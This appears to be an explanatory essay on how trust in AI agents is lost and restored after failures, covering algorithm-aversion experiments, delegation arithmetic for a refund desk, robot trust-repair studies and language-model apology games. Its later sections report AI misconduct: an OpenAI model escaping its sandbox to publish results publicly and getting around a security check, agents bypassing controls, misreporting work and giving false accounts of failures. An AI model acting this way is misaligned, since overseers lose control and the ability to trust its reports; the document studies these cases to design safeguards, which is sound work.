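weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

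If someone first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and settles on 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
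| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one person will find another attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction task, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. Academics' belief that people distrust algorithms may have become stronger than the evidence justified.

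In an experiment with 403 people, 88% chose to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate instead of another participant's, and 66% chose the algorithm's over their own. The difference suggests that some apparent distrust of machines is actually people's confidence in themselves.

This experiment used the air-passenger task from the 2015 studies, but participants had not seen the algorithm perform. In the later manuscript by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 47% of participants chose the model's forecasts over their own on the same task when they could not change the model's forecasts. They had been told the model's average error, which may have put some of them off, but their choice also covered 20 forecasts instead of one.

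Logg and colleagues consider their results consistent with the 2015 studies because their own experiments measured trust before participants received any feedback. People in the 2015 control groups, who had seen no errors, also preferred the model or were indifferent. Together, the experiments suggest that many people favour an algorithm at first and turn away from it after seeing it fail. However, Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

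Seventy professionals in American national security gave less weight to advice from any source than 301 members of the public did. Discounting an algorithm's advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate than the public's. An experienced refund clerk who rejects the agent's recommendations may be responding to its failures, or she may give little weight to anybody's advice.

### From forecasts to agents that act

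All these experiments concern forecasts, so their percentages should not be applied to AI agents that carry out work. A bad forecast in the laboratory costs a small bonus, whereas an agent's mistake can involve emailing a stranger, deleting a database or using somebody else's login. Participants also chose only between two ways of producing the same kind of number, while someone delegating to an agent can reduce its spending limit, add a review or hand over a smaller part of the task.

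The experiments also made errors unusually easy to see, because participants learned the right answer every time in the practice rounds. Someone who delegates payments to an agent may never discover that it paid the wrong customer. People who see few of an agent's failures may trust it too much for months, then suddenly lose confidence when a customer complains. The forecasting studies can't show how common this is.

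Still, as in the experiments, delegators can make the mistake of comparing an agent with perfection instead of with the alternative. After a failure, the supervisor should compare the agent's revised success rate with the clerk's error rate and cost, as she did before delegating.

### How delegators drift apart

A supervisor who takes work back after a failure also stops learning about the agent. Suppose she handles claims on which an error costs $500, starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 18 successes and 2 failures, and stops delegating for good once her estimate falls below the 89% bar. She will stop if the agent fails on any of the first six claims. An agent that is right 90% of the time is worth using, but it has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of failing that early.

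Two equally careful supervisors could therefore end up with opposite policies because one agent first failed on the third claim and the other on the thirtieth. If the first supervisor stopped delegating, she would have no new results to correct her estimate of the agent. She could keep collecting evidence by giving the agent a few suitable claims and having a clerk decide the same ones, with only the clerk's decisions taking effect.

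Researchers who followed 875 store managers found signs of a similar split. Managers who recognised the AI system's capability were very willing to delegate to it and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its involvement. The researchers call this a potential polarisation and trace it to a feedback loop in which managers' ongoing appraisal of the AI's performance changes their willingness to delegate, and that willingness in turn affects how capable they think the AI is.

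A record of decisions doesn't directly show willingness to delegate, so the researchers used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring an unobserved state from a sequence of observed actions. The model assumes that each manager is in one of several states at any time, that each state has its own probability of delegating, and that managers can move between states from one period to the next. It estimates those probabilities from all the managers' decisions, and can also estimate how something such as a recent appraisal of the AI affects the chance of moving between states.

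For a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that willing managers delegate a decision 90% of the time and reluctant ones 20% of the time, and that the two groups are equally common. One manager delegates four decisions out of five. If nobody changes state during that time, the probability that she is willing is

0.9⁴ × 0.1 / (0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.2⁴ × 0.8) ≈ 98%.

We can infer very little from her one refusal. It would count as a fall in willingness in a simple tally, but probably as ordinary variation under the model. A run of refusals after a bad result would be much stronger evidence that she had become reluctant.

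Managers who were highly willing to delegate also tended to perform better. Delegation may have improved their results, but good managers might also be quicker to see what the AI can do, or the AI might work better in some stores. In the last case, both groups could be right about how much to delegate. A manager has good reason to use the AI less if it predicts her local demand badly, and persuading her to delegate more would be a mistake.

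The study provides better evidence of how real delegators change over time than a one-off experiment does. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a single failure, because the feedback loop includes good results as well as bad ones.

### Failures people have lived through

The kind of failure affects whether people want to delegate again. In Mittal and colleagues' survey of frequent agent users, participants read about a failure and rated how likely they would be to delegate in future, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). An agent that bypassed safety or security controls deterred them most, with an average rating of 2.14, about 0.9 points below the average for other failures. This fits the argument that a breach of authority should count for more than an ordinary mistake.

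People who had experienced a given kind of failure were more willing to delegate than people who only imagined it. They rated their willingness 0.87 points higher than people who thought the failure plausible but had not experienced it, and 0.98 points higher than people who thought it implausible. These comparisons adjust for differences between participants and between kinds of failure.

This result seems to contradict the forecasting experiments, in which seeing a failure made people less willing to rely on the model. Mittal and colleagues compare their result to research on risky choices, where people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. Someone who has cleaned up after an agent may know that the damage took ten minutes to fix, while someone reading a description may imagine something much worse.

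Selection could produce the same pattern even if experience made no one more willing to delegate. The survey recruited people who still used agents often, so people who had given them up after a failure were unlikely to take part. Suppose 100 people experience a serious failure. Forty stop using agents and would rate their willingness at 1.5, while 60 continue and would rate it at 4. The average for all 100 is 3, but the average in a survey of current users would be 4. Adjusting for differences among the people who answered can't account for the 40 who are missing.

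Participants may also have had milder failures in mind than the ones they read about. For example, skipping a routine code check and disabling a firewall both count as bypassing a safeguard. A participant who had only seen an agent skip a check could truthfully report experience of such failures and still be willing to delegate.

The forecasting experiments avoid most of this problem because the researchers randomly chose who would see the model's errors. The survey asked about real agents and a much wider range of failures. To combine these strengths, researchers could follow new users from their first delegated task, record each failure, and keep contacting those who stop delegating.

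### Fewer firms plan to skip human approval

In the summer of 2026, organisations that use AI agents appeared to become much less willing to let them act without a person's approval. Plumb reports that 56% of respondents to VentureBeat's August survey worked at organisations that already allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. The figure was 75% in July. Both percentages exclude organisations that don't use autonomous agents.

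The question was about current and planned reliance, although the headline describes the result as a fall in trust. A firm may trust its agents as much as before and still require approval because a customer's contract or an insurer demands it. The 56% combines the 32% of respondents who said their organisations already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who said they were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

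The survey used a separate group of volunteers each month, so it didn't track the same firms over time. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of August's group, compared with 44% of July's. That can't easily explain the fall, because these buyers were more permissive than average in both months. Among buyers whose organisations used agents, the figure fell from 88% to 61%. But the July and August groups could differ in other ways, such as industry or the kind of agent they used.

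The cause is also unknown. Most respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail in front of customers. That would be a good reason for caution, but the survey doesn't show that those organisations were the ones that became stricter. Firms weren't giving up on automated testing either, since the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. They may have wanted the test results but decided that a person should still read them, which is reasonable when tests sometimes miss failures.

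### When the delegator is an AI agent

An AI agent that passes work to people also needs to revise its estimates of how often they make mistakes. Suppose the refund agent believes that a clerk gets 5% of damaged-goods claims wrong, and therefore keeps a claim only when it is at least 89% sure of its answer. If the 5% estimate is based on 100 checked decisions, one more error by the clerk raises it to 5.9% and lowers the agent's threshold for keeping a claim to about 88%. With only 20 checked decisions, the same error raises the estimate to 9.5% and lowers the threshold to about 84%.

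The larger change could be expensive if the clerk is as good as before. The agent would now keep a claim it is 85% sure about, at an expected cost of $7.50, when sending it to her would cost $5.50. It would also send her fewer claims and so get less evidence that she is still reliable, just as a supervisor who stops delegating learns less about the agent.

The agent can make this revision only if it has a record of the clerk's results. A language model that starts each claim with a fresh context has no record of her last mistake unless the surrounding software supplies one. But an agent that still has one of her mistakes in its context may give it too much weight, because the hundreds of decisions she got right aren't there. The desk should therefore use checked claims to calculate her error rate for each type of claim, and give the agent those figures.

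An agent that has the record may still not use it well. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after seeing its earlier results. But that experiment tested how models revise their confidence in themselves, and they might judge a clerk or another agent differently.

To test this directly, researchers could give an agent the choice of doing a task or handing it to a helper, make the helper fail at a known rate, and observe how the agent's choices change after each failure. They could compare those changes with the counting rule and repeat the test with the helper described as a person or as another AI agent. They should also include cases where the agent's own vague instruction caused the failure, because an agent that blames its own mistakes on a helper will stop using a helper that did nothing wrong.

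## Repairing trust and restoring authority

After the refund agent pays the wrong customer, a well-worded apology may raise the supervisor's trust without making the agent more accurate. Repairing the order lookup that caused the mistake would improve its accuracy, even if her trust stayed low. Raising trust without improving reliability to match can be expensive. If an apology persuaded her to drop the review while the agent still got 10% of requests wrong, the average cost of a request would rise from $2.02 to $5.20.

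### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Much of the research on repairing trust in machines concerns what robots say after a mistake. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes four kinds of statement and how researchers expect each to work. The refund agent's versions might be:

| Statement | How it might restore trust | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
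| Apology | Encourages forgiveness | "I'm sorry I paid the wrong customer." |
| Denial | Shifts the blame, often with inaccurate information | "The database must have given me the wrong record." |
| Explanation | Informs people about the cause | "Two customers had the same name, and I took the first result." |
| Promise | Turns attention from the past to the future | "I'll check the order number from now on." |

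Real apologies often combine an explanation with a promise. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six things an apology can contain: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, a promise, an offer to put things right and a request for forgiveness.

The best response to a failure may depend on whether it seems to show a lack of ability or a lack of integrity, meaning honesty and respect for principles. Misreading a photograph suggests the first, while using a forbidden login suggests the second. In experiments on how people judge each other, Kim and colleagues (2004) found that trust recovered better when the accused person apologised for a failure of ability but denied a failure of integrity. Denial also worked better when evidence of innocence emerged later, while apology worked better when evidence of guilt emerged. An agent's logs usually show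 what it did, so a false denial is likely to be discovered.

The explanation that restores the most trust may also be misleading. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which explanations worked best when they blamed outside factors and worst when they blamed a lack of integrity. An agent trained to win back its users' trust might learn to blame outside factors even when they didn't cause the failure.

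### Three mistakes in ten boxes

A repair that works once may not work after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes. Each participant's robot used one of the four kinds of statement.

None of the four responses fully restored people's ratings of the robot's overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore people's belief that the robot meant well, and worked about equally well. Denials were the least effective on every measure. People seem to have accepted the robot's good intentions while still doubting that it could do the job, which was reasonable.

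In *Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023), Robert says the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". But Esterwood notes that the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it can't show whether a repair worked after the first mistake but stopped working by the third.

Full restoration would also have been a mistake. The robot got three of its ten boxes wrong, which gave people good reason to lower their estimate of its ability. By the counting rule, a supervisor who began with a belief worth 18 successes and 2 failures should now expect a success rate of 83% instead of 90%.

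Two other experiments measured trust around each mistake. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) tested the same four statements on 100 people and found that the statements significantly affected trust only after the second mistake. With about 25 people per statement, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects after the first and third.

The larger experiment is *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), by Esterwood and Robert. They recruited 400 people online and split them into five groups of 80. In a virtual warehouse, the robot picked ten boxes and the participant checked each one against a serial number. In four of the groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Depending on the group, it then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. In the fifth group, it made no mistakes.

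Apologies and denials worked better on people who had rated the robot beforehand as more able to have feelings. For each extra point on that rating, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favourable with an apology and 0.32 points more favourable with a denial. The rating made no significant difference when the robot made a promise or said nothing. Esterwood and Robert found no clear sign that any statement became more or less effective between the first mistake and the third.

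The robot's mistakes were fixed in advance, so nothing it said could make it more reliable. Participants who trusted it more because it sounded sorry did so for a bad reason. Esterwood and Robert suggest that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to believe that robots have feelings, but warn that this may deceive people and lead them to trust a robot that can't do the task.

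Promises are also risky because people can see when a robot breaks one. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a broken promise lowered trust more sharply than simpler repairs did. The refund agent shouldn't promise never to pay the wrong customer again unless somebody has made that mistake impossible.

### What an agent's apology predicts

One argument for ignoring an agent's apology is that the agent loses nothing by apologizing and doesn't have to act differently afterward. An agent that starts the next claim with a fresh context may not have a record of the apology.

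An apology is evidence of improvement only if the agent is more likely to give one when it is about to do better. At the refund desk, a retry after one failure has a 25% chance of success. If the agent apologises after every failure, the chance after an apology is still 25%. If it apologised before 90% of successful retries but only 30% of unsuccessful ones, the chance after an apology would be

0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 50%.

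Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether language models' apologies predict their next action. Four models each played against a copy of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10.

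The researchers told the agents how the previous round had ended. Each agent then chose whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's message before making its next move. The first experiment had 8,160 games. In the second, which had 480, an agent that apologised could also compensate the other agent by taking over some of that agent's penalty points.

| | Cooperated after apologising (both had defected) | Cooperated without apologising (both had defected) | Paid compensation (it alone had defected) | Both cooperated after compensation |
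|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Too few cases | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Too few cases | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

After mutual defection, an apology from Claude predicted more cooperation, but one from Mistral predicted less. GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually cooperated after apologising, but they apologised after almost every defection, so their apologies added little information beyond which model was playing. A delegator therefore needs a record of how an agent behaves after apologising to interpret its apology, and once she has that record, the apology itself is of little further use.

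Compensation did not reliably make apologies more informative. After Claude alone had defected, both players cooperated next in 9 of the 16 games where it apologised without paying, compared with 3 of the 14 where it paid. The payments also had no effect on later scores, so the loss was only nominal. If the refund agent's vendor repaid the firm $50 for each undetected mistake, the vendor would lose real money and have a reason to prevent further mistakes.

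In the same experiment, when GPT-5.5 had defected alone and apologised, it cooperated on its next move 96% of the time, but the copy it had exploited did so only 66% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 99% and 46%. An AI delegator might similarly refuse to trust a delegate that was about to behave well.

The models chose when to apologise, so the results don't show that apologising changed anyone's behaviour. Claude also sometimes described defecting as cooperation, so some of its broken commitments may reflect confusion about the game. Cooperating in a game also doesn't show that an agent can do a job well, since an agent that always cooperates after apologising could still misread the next receipt.

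### What a good explanation adds

An explanation can help the supervisor decide what to delegate next, even if the apology around it is not useful. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a short and a long version of a delivery robot's explanation. In the short version, which is vague, the robot says only that it mixed up the room numbers. The long version is useful because the robot says that a smudge on its cameras confused it and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. The hotel or hospital using the robot can then check the lens and inspect it regularly in future.

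Suppose a run of failures at the refund desk makes the supervisor consider taking all requests back from the agent, which would cost $4.00 a request. If an accurate explanation shows her that the failures are confined to damaged-goods claims, she can take back only those and bring the average cost to $1.92. The explanation is then worth up to $2.08 a request.

A wrong explanation could lead the supervisor to fix something that isn't broken, and failed agents can give false accounts, as the Replit agent did. She should therefore treat an explanation as a prediction to test. If the agent says it relied on the customer's description because the courier's page was slow, the logs should show the delay, and the agent should decide the claim correctly when the page loads normally. If it fails again, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

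### Changing the terms

After a failure, people who use agents often seem to rely more on changing the conditions the agent works under than on better apologies. When Mittal and colleagues asked survey participants what they would do after a failure, the most common longer-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36%). Participants tended to propose changing permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, and adding manual checks when it had misreported its work or gamed the measure of success.

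One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the work and began stating the limits of each task. They also began reading every change before accepting it, instead of trusting the agent's summary. A second participant limited the agent's time and repeated attempts, and required approval before it expanded a task. Both rated the failure as minor and were willing to delegate again, even though both had thrown away work. Their ratings may have reflected how easily they recovered from the failure.

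People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to favour new instructions and manual checks. They may have learned from experience which remedies are practical, but perhaps also which are least trouble. The survey did not test whether any of the remedies prevented another failure.

These remedies differ in what makes them work:

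| Remedy | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Promise or new instruction | The agent's compliance | The agent ignores or misreads it |
| Spending or time limit in the software | The software | The limit is too high, or the agent passes the work to another agent |
| Narrower permission | The payment system or database | The agent finds another login |
| One-day hold on payments | The payment system, and someone noticing the mistake | Nobody notices in time |
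| Manual check | The reviewer's attention | The reviewer stops reading carefully |

Software limits, permissions and holds restrict the agent whatever it decides, as long as it has no way around them. A new instruction is a good remedy if the old one was unclear, but a weak one if the agent ignored a clear instruction. For example, if the agent changes a customer's bank details despite an explicit ban, the supervisor should remove its access to bank details rather than restate the ban. A manual check may catch a mistake before it affects the customer, but it does not restrain the agent.

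### Giving authority back in stages

The supervisor should restore authority according to what the agent has shown since the failure. Suppose it paid the wrong customer because it searched by name and took the first result. She could proceed as follows:

1. Find and fix the cause. The desk changes the lookup so that it accepts only order numbers.
2. Test the failed claim and similar ones. In a test copy, the agent handles that claim several times and then 30 others from customers who share a name.
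3. Restore narrower rights. At first a clerk approves every payment. The agent may then settle claims of up to $5 alone, with a cap of $50 a day instead of the old $400.
4. State in advance what will widen or withdraw those rights. The $20 limit returns after 100 checked claims with no more than five errors and no payment to the wrong customer. One such payment brings back approval for everything, and using a login that nobody issued ends the delegation.

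The failed claim needs several reruns because an unrepaired agent that would repeat the mistake in 30% of attempts would still pass a single rerun 70% of the time. It would pass nine in a row only about 4% of the time. Testing similar claims is also necessary because a fix may work only for the customer who complained.

Allowing five errors keeps the test fair to a good agent. An agent that gets 96% of claims right has about a 79% chance of meeting that condition, compared with about 6% for one that gets 90% right. The ban on paying the wrong customer is stricter because the desk has supposedly removed the cause, so another such payment would suggest the diagnosis was wrong.

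Writing the conditions down in advance also makes it harder for the supervisor to relax them after a good week or tighten them after one angry email. She may still need to change them if she learns something new, but she should record why.

A clerk who stops receiving damaged-goods claims after a mistake needs a similar way to regain them. The desk should tell her the conditions for doing so and let her explain the mistake. If the agent didn't send her the photograph, for example, the mistake shouldn't count against her record.

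### OpenAI's suspended model

OpenAI followed a similar procedure with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use and that the company's existing tests had not covered. In one, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed a benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block such access.

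In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and got around a security check that had blocked it. Some of these steps could have looked acceptable on their own, so approving actions one at a time was not enough.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained this model to retain them better. It added monitoring that covers the whole session and can pause it for the user to review, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

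OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and kept monitoring the model.

This is a useful example of restoring authority in stages, but outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran or what share of bad actions the safeguards caught. It acknowledges that a replayed model may not attempt the same action again, so a replay with no bad actions doesn't necessarily show that the safeguards worked.

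The severity ratings are also questionable. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that could have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. If the timeout helped lower the rating, the rating may understate the harm a similar command could do.

By 20 July, several weeks after it began restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI could only report circumvention it was able to notice. The post also doesn't specify what would lead OpenAI to widen access or withdraw it again. The refund supervisor would need to set both conditions before restoring the agent's rights.

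### What survives a model update

The OpenAI case also shows why a good record may not carry over to a new model. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, while the new one often kept trying. The sandbox's good record was therefore partly due to the earlier models' tendency to stop. A more capable model could make an unchanged safeguard less reliable.

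When the refund agent's vendor replaces the underlying model, the supervisor should ask what each part of the record depended on. The agent's accuracy with photographs depends heavily on the model, so she needs to measure it again. A $20 limit enforced by the payment system should work with any model, although she should check that the new version has no other way to pay. The reviewer's catch rate may change too, because a new model can make mistakes that the reviewer isn't used to looking for.

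Even when the old score is no longer useful, the desk can reuse the old claims to test the new version. Running it on 1,000 claims with checked answers would cost about $200. A fresh trial of the same size would cost about $3,200, because a clerk would also have to spend $3 worth of time deciding each claim. The supervisor should leave out claims that depend on a refund policy no longer in force, and add recent ones in case customers' requests have changed.

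She should compare the two versions claim by claim as well as overall. Suppose the old version got 900 of 1,000 claims right. The new one gets 50 of the other 100 right but gets 20 wrong that the old version got right. Its score rises to 930, but those 20 claims may show a new weakness. If most of them are large missing-parcel claims, the upgrade could cost the firm money despite the better score.

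Rerunning finished claims mostly tests the agent's decisions, not what it does when something blocks its work. The supervisor should also run test claims in which the courier's site refuses the agent's login. She should then check the logs to see whether the new version stops and reports the problem, as the delegation agreement requires. Until the new version passes both kinds of test, it should have the narrower rights she would give an agent returning after a failure, even if the old version had earned more.
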